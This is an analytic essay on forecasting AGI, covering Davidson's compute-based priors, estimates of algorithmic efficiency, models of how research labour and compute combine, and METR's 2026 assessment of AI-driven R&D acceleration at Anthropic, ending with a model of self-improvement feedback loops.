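| Evolution of the nervous system | 10^41 FLOP | Even chance of AGI by this level, or 80% in the log-uniform version |

The two-week marker is based on the idea that the first AGI will need at least as much computing power as a brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to find and fix its faults.

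In the lifetime version, Davidson ignores the two-week marker and counts from one dollar's worth of compute in 1956. The upbringing marker is about 60 doublings above that. GPT-3 was already within a factor of about three of it, so this forecaster would have put the chance of AGI by 2020 at nearly 50%. That failure counts heavily against further success, and the chance by 2036 is 8.9% in the cautious scenario and 16% in the aggressive one. (The rounded inputs above give 8.5% and 15%.)

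The evolutionary version starts at the two-week marker and gives AGI an even chance of arriving over the next twenty orders of magnitude. GPT-3 was 300 times above the starting point, so only about 2.5 of them had passed. The cautious scenario adds 3.3, for a chance of

3.3/(20+2.5+3.3) = 13%,

and the aggressive one adds 6.3, for 22%. It seems odd that evolution should give a higher forecast than a human upbringing, when it took 10^17 times as much computation. The reason is that this forecaster has seen so little failure.

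The log-uniform version spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the same twenty orders of magnitude and leaves 20% for AGI needing more compute than evolution used. Each tenfold increase in compute starts with a 4% chance of producing AGI. This rises to about 4.5% after ruling out the first few increases, which GPT-3 covered without producing AGI. The resulting probability of AGI is 15% in the cautious scenario and 29% in the aggressive one.

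He weights the three biological versions and the exchange-rate method equally:

| Method | $100 million run by 2036 | $100 billion run by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, X = 5 | 7.0% | 13% |
| Lifetime marker | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary marker | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

Averaging the two scenarios gives his 15%, with a range of 2% to 25%. When he also allows for 0.5 virtual successes, the central figure falls to 13%, though he keeps the 15% in his summary.

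The markers are easy to criticize. According to Astral Codex Ten, the evolutionary estimate mostly counts the computation in nematodes, because all other animals add almost nothing to the total. It is hard to see why the number of worms that have ever lived should determine how much compute an engineer needs. But the exact number has little effect on the forecast. Astral Codex Ten puts the evolutionary estimate at 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Davidson's figure, and using it lowers the probability only from 13% to 11%.

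How one combines the markers matters much more. If the count started at two weeks of brain activity and gave an even chance of AGI by the end of a human upbringing, half the probability would fall within three orders of magnitude. The chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 30–50%, according to Open Philanthropy's edition. Davidson rejects this combination because he considers such precision unreasonable for hypotheses this speculative. He is probably right, but this means he chose the combinations partly by their results, so the agreement between the two methods is weaker support than it seems.

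### How much the later start date adds

Two of the four methods count failures only from 10^21 FLOP, which Google had passed by 2016 with GNMT, so they exclude nearly sixty years of earlier research. Davidson attributes most of the rise in his central estimate, from about 10% to 15%, to this late start.

One can test this by changing the start date and keeping everything else the same. For the first two methods below, that means keeping the chance per step at the start. For the log-uniform prior, it means spreading the 80% over the whole range from one dollar's worth of compute in 1956 to evolution's 10^41 FLOP. In each pair the cautious scenario comes first:

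| Method | Failures counted from 1956 | Failures counted from 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, X = 5 | 6.9%, 12% | 10%, 18% |
| Evolutionary marker | 8.1%, 14% | 13%, 22% |
| Log-uniform | 13%, 24% | 15%, 28% |

The start date affects the first two methods a lot and the third only slightly. The log-uniform figure is high mainly because of its upper limit, which assumes that evolution's compute would probably be enough.

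If all four methods counted from 1956, Davidson's average would be about 13% instead of 15%. The late start accounts for a little under half of the rise from 9.5%, and the markers account for the rest. Leaving out the two late-start methods would lower the average to 11%, but would also remove the log-uniform prior's upper limit. Either way, most of the gap between 4% and 15% remains without the late start.

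The same change barely changes the estimates from the other units. Counting calendar years from 2016 gives 16/(299+4+16), or 5.0%, compared with 4.2% from 1956. The start date matters more for compute because the record grew so much before 2016 that including those years adds many more failures.

The case for a late start depends on how far one accepts the argument for compute. If AGI was impossible without brain-scale hardware, then failures on much weaker machines are not evidence about our chances now, and we should ignore them. Davidson finds this plausible only if compute is an important driver of progress, and gives it half the weight. But someone who accepts the argument should also hesitate to use the exchange rate from 1956, since that method assumes that going from one dollar's worth of compute to two has a real chance of producing AGI.

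### The 2021 scenarios and what happened

Davidson's $100 million scenario was conservative, as he said. Spending on the largest runs had risen more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, and at that rate it would have reached $100 million by about 2023. The scenario also implied that compute would grow 1.6-fold a year after 2020, down from 1.9-fold a year between 1956 and 2020. Even the aggressive scenario required only 2.5-fold annual growth.

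GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the cautious scenario puts the largest training run in 2036 at about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 had already reached about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025. The compute used in the largest run had therefore doubled 10.7 times in five years, close to the 11.1 doublings that the scenario projects over sixteen. xAI reached this level partly by spending about $500 million, five times what Davidson assumed for 2036.

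The aggressive scenario ends at 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP, or 1,300 times Grok 4. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, a 1,300-fold rise takes

ln 1,300 / ln 5 ≈ 4.5 years,

which would be around the start of 2030. With the slower growth rates discussed earlier, it would happen later but still before 2036:

| Annual growth from Grok 4 | Largest run reaches 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP |
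|---|---|
| 5× (trend since 2020) | Around the start of 2030 |
| 3.6× (the same trend without longer runs) | Early 2031 |
| 2.5× (growth in chip sales) | Spring 2033 |

These dates come from arithmetic and are not forecasts by Davidson or Epoch AI. They start from Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which is uncertain because it relies largely on public statements from xAI that were often vague. If the estimate is three times too high, the first date should be about eight months later. Whether growth will continue is a bigger uncertainty, because chip supply and investment may not keep up. If performance per dollar keeps improving at its recent rate, the run in the first row would cost about $110 billion.

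The comparison shows that the cautious scenario was far too low. A forecaster in 2021 who had known how fast compute would grow should have given that scenario no weight, and the average of the four methods would have been at least 20% instead of 15%.

It doesn't show that Davidson's chance of AGI per step is right. Almost all the steps in the cautious scenario have happened, and if we rule out AGI through the end of 2025, none of them produced it. The four methods had given those steps about an 11% chance of producing AGI, so their failure is only weak evidence against the methods. If we count those steps as failures, the exchange-rate method gives a 6% chance of AGI between Grok 4 and the end of the aggressive scenario, and the four methods average about 10%.

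Faster growth in effective compute affects forecasts very differently in models that treat AGI as a fixed target than under the 2021 rule. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra's assumptions implied it would grow 3.6-fold a year. Estimates based on data from 2020 to 2025 and on companies' plans put the growth at 10.7-fold. When a critic, John Crox, put these rates into a model that Davidson published in 2023, which builds on Cotra's, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. In that model, enough effective compute produces AGI, so faster growth brings the date forward. Under the 2021 rule, faster growth only adds chances to develop AGI, and each failure lowers the estimated probability that the next chance will succeed.

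The rule also ignores why compute is growing, just as it ignores why many researchers suddenly join the field. Davidson notes that a $100 billion run is plausible only if earlier investments produce impressive and profitable systems. Companies have raised their spending partly because AI products earn money, so the growth in compute is evidence that the research is going well. The person in isolation, who is told only the size of each year's largest run, could reasonably infer from a thousandfold rise in five years that someone had seen results worth paying for.

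## Whether compute and researchers can be counted separately

AI progress depends on both researchers and compute, so a forecaster who counts only one credits it with progress that also required the other. Researchers often need a large experiment to learn whether an idea works, and people have to decide what a data centre runs. Both inputs have also grown at the same time, so the historical record is consistent with many ways of dividing the credit between them.

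Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure growth in research effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by how much companies spend on each. They estimate that staff at the leading laboratories and the compute available for experiments have both roughly tripled each year. Research effort has then tripled too, whether staff account for 10% of the budget or 80%, so these figures can't reveal the right weights. The weights matter only once the growth rates separate. If staff kept tripling while compute grew 1.5-fold, effort would double with 40% of the weight on staff and grow 2.6-fold with 80%. (The averages are on a logarithmic scale.)

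The two inputs may also depend on each other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that a shortage of compute for experiments could limit how much researchers achieve.

### Effective compute

The usual way to put hardware and research on one scale is effective compute, which treats better software as extra hardware. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

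Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency differ enormously. Epoch AI collected most of the following:

| Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of pre-training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Statistical model of mostly pre-training, allowing for differences between developers | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Statistical model of benchmark scores | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Simpler regression on benchmark scores | 20× | 7× to 40× |
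| Fall in compute needed for a given score, 2023–2025, median | 16× | 2× to 30,000×, depending on the score |
| The same data, weighted average | About 60× | As above |

The first four ranges are 95% intervals. The ranges are wide partly because few models have both a reliable compute estimate and a comparable score. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extending that one comparison over a year would imply a gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold.

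The estimates also measure different things. The last two rows of the table track how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached. This can happen much faster than progress at the frontier, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an earlier language model, and took 3% as much compute to train. This is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if one leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Developers can't use this method to reach a new level of capability, because it requires a larger model to learn from.

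At the frontier, it may not be possible to put a useful number on the gain. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the source of the 44-fold ImageNet gain that Davidson used, warns that this figure may greatly understate progress, because old methods might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to achieve what new methods have just made possible. Catch-up rates are the easiest to measure, but they are the least relevant to a forecast of AGI because it depends on capabilities that nobody has reached.

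### Gains that appear only at large scale

Multiplying compute by a software gain assumes that the gain is the same for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training small language models with old and new designs. Epoch AI's comparison between the LSTM and the modern transformer comes from these experiments, which also included a transformer without several later improvements.

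A model's error in predicting text falls towards a floor as training compute rises. For each tenfold increase in compute, the part of the error above the floor fell by about 14% in the LSTM and 19% in the modern transformer. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Removing the later improvements made the transformer less efficient but barely changed how fast its error fell.

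Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

| Change | Gain in efficiency by 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7× |
| Other improvements, similar at every scale | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The advantages of the transformer and of the better balance both depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. (The 20,000-fold gain that Epoch AI reported from this research applies to a larger run and does not match the figures in the paper's current version.)

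The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers with the same design and ever more compute, so the series contains no new discoveries. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays constant at twice that of a simpler transformer.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the threefold estimate in the table's first row, had judged this kind of gain negligible. When its statistical model allowed better algorithms to change how quickly error falls with scale, the estimated changes were very small. But the analysis used published models, whose compute grew as their algorithms improved, so gains that come with time are hard to separate from gains that come with scale. Gundlach and colleagues could vary algorithms and scale independently, so their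 evidence is more direct.

Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is also much smaller in scale. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. Even if their measurements at 10^16 FLOP are right, the total gain could be anything from 485-fold to 35,860-fold if the true difference in slope between the LSTM and the transformer were 25% smaller or larger. Someone might also find settings that make large LSTMs work better, since researchers have put far more effort into scaling transformers. But in every case they tried, most of the gain still came from the two changes that depend on scale.

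Scale can't explain all software progress. The total gain of 3,360-fold implies about 2.1-fold a year, well below the tenfold rate that Epoch AI considers most likely. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Epoch AI attributes much of the difference to better data, including carefully filtered text and examples written by other models. It also notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

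### Research progress that depends on compute

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better software would have made models trained with a constant 10^16 FLOP, roughly the budget of a notable model in 2013, only about 20 times as efficient by 2023, a gain of 31% a year. For developers whose training budgets grew 4.1-fold a year, the trend for notable models, efficiency rose 2.1-fold a year.

These figures divide the growth in effective compute into three parts. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds came from physical compute and an eighth from software that helps even at small scale. The remaining fifth or so required both researchers to discover methods and developers to use them in larger runs. Counts of researcher-years and of computation could each include that last part, and a forecaster who added the two would then count it twice.

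The division matters most if compute growth slows. In the series of modern transformers, efficiency grows by 63% a year while compute grows 4.1-fold. A forecaster who attributes the 63% to new discoveries would expect it to continue when compute slows. If it comes from scale, it slows as well:

| Growth in physical compute per year | Growth in effective compute if the 63% continues | Growth in effective compute if the 63% depends on scale |
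|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 6.7× | 6.7× |
| 2.5× | 4.1× | 3.4× |
| 1.5× | 2.4× | 1.7× |
| None | 1.6× | None |

The last column is based on the assumptions that efficiency is a power of compute and that researchers discover nothing new. It shows how much a forecaster could overestimate progress by extending software and hardware trends separately, but it isn't a forecast.

Slower compute growth could also make new methods harder to discover. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers may not recognise its value until they can run a large one. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described the opposite problem, in which many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale.

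Researchers could still make progress with fixed compute if they found methods that help at every scale or built better training data. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks such methods are probably hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already, but is less sure about data. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should therefore expect software progress to slow somewhat, but has little basis for assuming it would stop.

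### A formula for two inputs

To describe how much researchers can achieve when compute is scarce, economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. Let K be the compute available for research, L the amount of research labour and F the resulting research effort, each set to 1 today. Then

F = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

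The constant α is the weight on compute, and ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ).

If ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum, and more of one input can fully make up for less of the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes K^α L^(1−α), so a 1% rise in a given input raises effort by the same percentage however much of each input there already is. If ρ is negative, economists call the inputs complements, because extra researchers achieve less and less without extra compute. As ρ approaches negative infinity, effort approaches the smaller of the two inputs.

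With α at 0.5 and compute held fixed, hiring more researchers has these effects:

| ρ | σ | Ten times the researchers | A hundred times | No limit on researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | 5.5× | 50.5× | No ceiling |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 5.7× |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, leaving only the compute term, so effort approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). The difference between a ρ of 0 and a ρ of −0.2 is small for a tenfold increase in researchers but very large for a millionfold increase.

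### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity for AI research from their data on four leading laboratories, 27 company-years in all. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The elasticity is the percentage change in compute per employee for each 1% change in relative prices.

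With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which makes them good substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when raw compute was replaced with the number of "near-frontier experiments" a company can run, meaning experiments of a fixed size relative to its main training run. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. Both results held qualitatively under changes to the sample and some of the assumptions.

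The two versions give different results because compute got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. If compute gets 30% cheaper while the main training run grows fourfold, each operation costs 0.7 times as much as before, but an experiment at one-hundredth the size of the main run costs 2.8 times as much. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If one counts operations, that share grew as the price fell, which suggests companies could use compute in place of labour. If one counts experiments, it grew as the price rose, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

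The raw-compute version has better data. But if it were correct, adding the size of the main training run to the calculation shouldn't change the elasticity, and it changes it completely. Experiments of a fixed absolute size may also become less informative as models grow.

The estimate for experiments, however, has a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how a company divides its compute, from OpenAI in 2024, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute at every company. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data contain no independent information about experiments, and the estimate depends on how staff numbers changed with prices and training compute. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs took a much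 smaller share of its compute in 2024, which suggests a very different division.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. They suggest that labs give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Until a company publishes such data, the choice between 2.58 and zero depends mostly on whether one thinks experiments must get larger as models do.

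### How much unlimited researchers could achieve

Without good estimates for AI, people have borrowed the elasticity of substitution from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI used 0.7, a figure for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They argued that with complements this strong, any acceleration driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought calculates that this ρ would limit research to about six times its present speed, however many researchers joined. A ρ of −0.2 would raise the limit to about 30 times.

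Forethought considers ceilings below about 10 implausible and ceilings below 30 somewhat implausible, because a laboratory with unlimited skilled labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and get more from small ones. It concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. This judgement is based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could accept the low ceiling instead.

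The ceiling also depends heavily on α, which Forethought sets at 0.5 and treats as less important. If companies divide their budgets well, α should equal compute's current share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would make α two-thirds. The ceiling then falls from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4. A forecaster who accepts Forethought's range for ρ could still expect a low ceiling.

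Neither value of ρ has much support outside the conditions in which economists measured it. Forethought notes that the ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies only about twofold, whereas unlimited AI researchers would change it by many orders of magnitude. Factories can do little with ten times as many workers in the short run, but owners eventually redesign production around their most abundant input, so long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero. These studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

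The history of AI is a better test, because the ratio of compute to researchers has already changed greatly. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, while labour devoted to frontier research grew by three or four, so compute per researcher rose between 10,000-fold and 100,000-fold.

If ρ had been −0.4 throughout and the two inputs were equally important now, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that a 1% increase in researchers would have raised research effort by only 0.01% to 0.02%. Almost all the benefit would have come from adding compute, which is hard to reconcile with how much researchers achieved at the time. The formula also implies that companies should have spent a smaller share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, but the share grew.

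This argument works well against complements measured in raw compute, but much less well against those measured in experiments. The number of near-frontier experiments hasn't grown by eight orders of magnitude, because training runs have grown too. Forethought thinks that the number the world can run has fallen significantly, and that algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments were a bottleneck. However, a company that raises its budget for a model from $1 million to $100 million can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the model's size by spending an additional 50% of that budget. So the number of experiments each company can run may have held steady even if the world's total fell.

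A better algorithm may also relieve the shortage of experiments, because doubling efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. But the laboratory gets no extra experiments if it also uses the improvement to build a more capable main model and its experiments must match that model's capability. Much of the disagreement between Forethought and its critics is therefore about whether small experiments can predict the results of large training runs.

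### Counting trials with two inputs

If both inputs grow at the same rate, the formula gives the same number of trials for any α and ρ. For example, if staff and research compute both triple each year, effort also triples, which makes 110 trials a year when each trial is a 1% increase in effort.

The counts separate when one input grows faster. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 11% a year and research compute grows 2.5-fold, with α at 0.5. After five years, the field has 1.7 times as many researchers and 98 times as much compute:

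| How the inputs combine | Research effort after five years | 1% rises in effort |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (ρ = 1) | 50× | 392 |
| Weighted average of growth rates (ρ = 0) | 13× | 256 |
| Mild complements (ρ = −0.2) | 8.6× | 216 |
| Stronger complements (ρ = −0.4) | 6.1× | 181 |
| Scarcer input only | 1.7× | 52 |

These counts don't translate directly into probabilities, since a rule that adds future trials also adds past failures. But they can help a forecaster choose a unit under each assumption. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, the faster-growing input soon dominates the sum, so a forecaster could count only compute with little loss of accuracy. If they are strict complements, the slower-growing input eventually limits the rate of progress. Research labour has grown much more slowly than compute since 1956, which would favour counting researcher-years.

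Present conditions don't fit the strict case. Leading companies pay very high salaries for researchers and also buy as much compute as they can get, which they would have no reason to do if more of either added nothing. A rule with a ρ near zero, which gives weight to both growth rates, is therefore the most defensible for the next few years. The scarcer input could change over longer periods. If compute growth slowed while the supply of research labour rose sharply, a forecaster who treats the two as strong complements would have to switch from counting researchers to counting compute.

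## Counting research done by AI systems

Until recently, a laboratory that wanted more research labour had to hire people or have its staff work longer hours. Now it can also run more copies of an AI agent. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Staff numbers don't include the work those models did. A researcher-year is no longer a clear unit, because the supply of research labour now depends on how many chips a company gives to agents, how much compute each agent needs, and how good the agents are.

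### Turning chips into researchers

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and sets aside 10,000 chips for agents, and each chip can run five agents at once, for a total of 50,000 agents. An agent can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000, so measured in hours the agents supply 219,000 researcher-years each year. If the laboratory then doubles the number of chips, and better software halves the compute each agent needs, the figure rises to 876,000 without any new staff.

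Research would not go nearly 220 times as fast, even though adding the original 219,000 to the 1,000 people gives a 220-fold increase in research labour. If agents can do 60% of the tasks and people must do the rest, then in the strictest version of Benjamin Jones's model, even unlimited agents make research only 2.5 times as fast. Someone also has to check the agents' work and throw some of it away. Cunningham and colleagues warn that agents improving algorithms on their own may quickly use up the easy gains, in which case the last thousand agents would add much less than the first thousand.

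A forecaster who counts agents as people can also count the same chips twice. If a laboratory moves a tenth of its research compute from experiments to running agents, its total research compute doesn't change. A forecaster who counts both research compute and agent labour would still record a big increase in effort, even though the laboratory is running fewer experiments.

To allow for skill, Cunningham and colleagues write the number of effective AI researchers as

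N = K × C^γ,

where K is the compute used to run agents, C is the capability of the model, and γ (gamma) is the value of better agents relative to more of them. They take C from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Older estimates imply a γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so one more ECI point is worth as much as 16% to 35% more compute for agents. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. With the same compute, agents based on the newer model would therefore count as 11 to 120 times as much labour. The tenfold gap comes entirely from γ, and Cunningham and colleagues caution that the estimates of γ are out of date and combine two studies of different tasks.

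A safer method weights agents by what the laboratory spends on them, as one can already do for staff and experiments. Suppose the budget is 30% staff, 60% compute for experiments and 10% compute for agents. If staff grow 1.5-fold in a year, experimental compute 2.5-fold and agent compute tenfold, research effort grows about 2.5-fold, compared with 2.1-fold if agents are left out. A tenfold rise in agents therefore makes a modest difference, as long as the laboratory divides its budget sensibly. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any laboratory spends on running agents for research.

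### METR's investigation of Anthropic

One can ask whether a company that uses many AI agents is making faster progress, rather than count the agents. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the project, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

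The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI and includes models the company has not released. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year now brings about as much progress as two did earlier. An earlier public document for one of the models, Haiku 5.5, put the figure at 1.7, and METR attributes the difference to the newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

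The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on the choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Overall, METR judges that progress has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. For a forecast of AGI, which any developer might build, 1.4 is arguably a better starting point than 1.9.

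METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which implies that the other sources of progress sped up by more than the headline figure. If training compute had accounted for half of Anthropic's earlier progress and kept contributing at the same rate, the other half would have to run 2.8 times as fast to make total progress 1.9 times as fast.

It is harder to say how much of this acceleration comes from AI. METR estimates about 80%, but calls that figure very uncertain. Taken literally, it means that without AI's help, Anthropic's progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, so the speedup doesn't prove that AI was responsible, even though staff were using more AI at the time.

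The index may exaggerate the change too. It covers well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Chan and Huamani also report this caveat in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Infobae adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

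Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The full version ran to about 100 pages. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the public version relies mainly on the benchmark index and a few other estimates. Readers therefore have some basis for judging the 1.9 but very little for judging the 80%.

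Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He also said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

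Anthropic's earlier public statements were less informative than its private ones. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. A reader could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

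### Faster workers and faster research

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for the Claude Mythos 5 model. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size, framing and the coarseness of its questions, and said that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

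The meaning of such a number is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a test for a previous claim of a fourfold gain. If the claim is true, Anthropic should be indifferent between having its AI systems and having no AI but technical employees who all do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely.

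Even a true twelvefold gain in labour would be compatible with METR's estimate. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, matching its share of development costs, compute has the rest, and neither is a strict bottleneck, then twelve times the labour with the same compute gives 12^(1/3), or about 2.3, times the effort. The gap between 12 and 2 therefore doesn't prove that the polls are badly wrong, though they may be.

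Counting output has similar problems. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues note that technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models made the ratings. Even if supervision took no time and staff put all the hours they saved into the other 74% of the work, output would rise by a factor of only 1/0.74, or about 1.35. A 26% share therefore can't account for a doubling of output unless Claude also speeds up the work that people lead.

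That roughly matches METR's interviews, in which staff attributed the acceleration mainly to AI assistance and much less to work that AI does alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers and had them work alone. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with an OpenAI model went similarly. These are only two cases, with older models than the ones METR studied, but they suggest that the agents lacked scientific judgement, which a benchmark of well-specified tasks would hardly measure.

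Evidence from OpenAI is also less dramatic. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads the company's results on real research tasks as flat. This doesn't contradict a speed-up at Anthropic, but it is a reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to every developer. It also casts doubt on long extrapolations from the 26%, which the index reached when it had covered only six months. thezvi quotes one such extrapolation, by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly almost complete by the end of that year.

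### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

A one-time doubling would matter much less than a doubling that leads to another. Cunningham and colleagues model the possible feedback as a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models help people do research, and the extra research produces better algorithms. At each step, an elasticity measures the percentage change in the result for a 1% change in the cause. The product of these elasticities is the strength of the loop. If it is above 1, progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no more people or chips. If it is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

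They estimate the loop from three quantities:

- The returns to research are about 1, because research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.
- Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points (6.5 points for each unit of its natural logarithm).
- The increase in research effort from one more ECI point is unknown.

For the product to exceed 1, the missing number must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a rough estimate from Anthropic's staff, who reported a fourfold gain in productivity after models had improved by 16 points. Since 4^(1/16) is 1.09, each point added about 9% to productivity. That makes the product about 0.56, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. A 10% gain in efficiency would lead to a further gain of 5.5%, then 3.1%, and so on towards zero.

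A loop this weak can still speed up progress substantially. Adding up all the rounds gives 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. If staff and compute kept growing at their usual rates, capabilities would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as without the loop, and the pace would then level off. METR's finding that the pace of progress has roughly doubled is therefore what one might expect from feedback that isn't self-sustaining.

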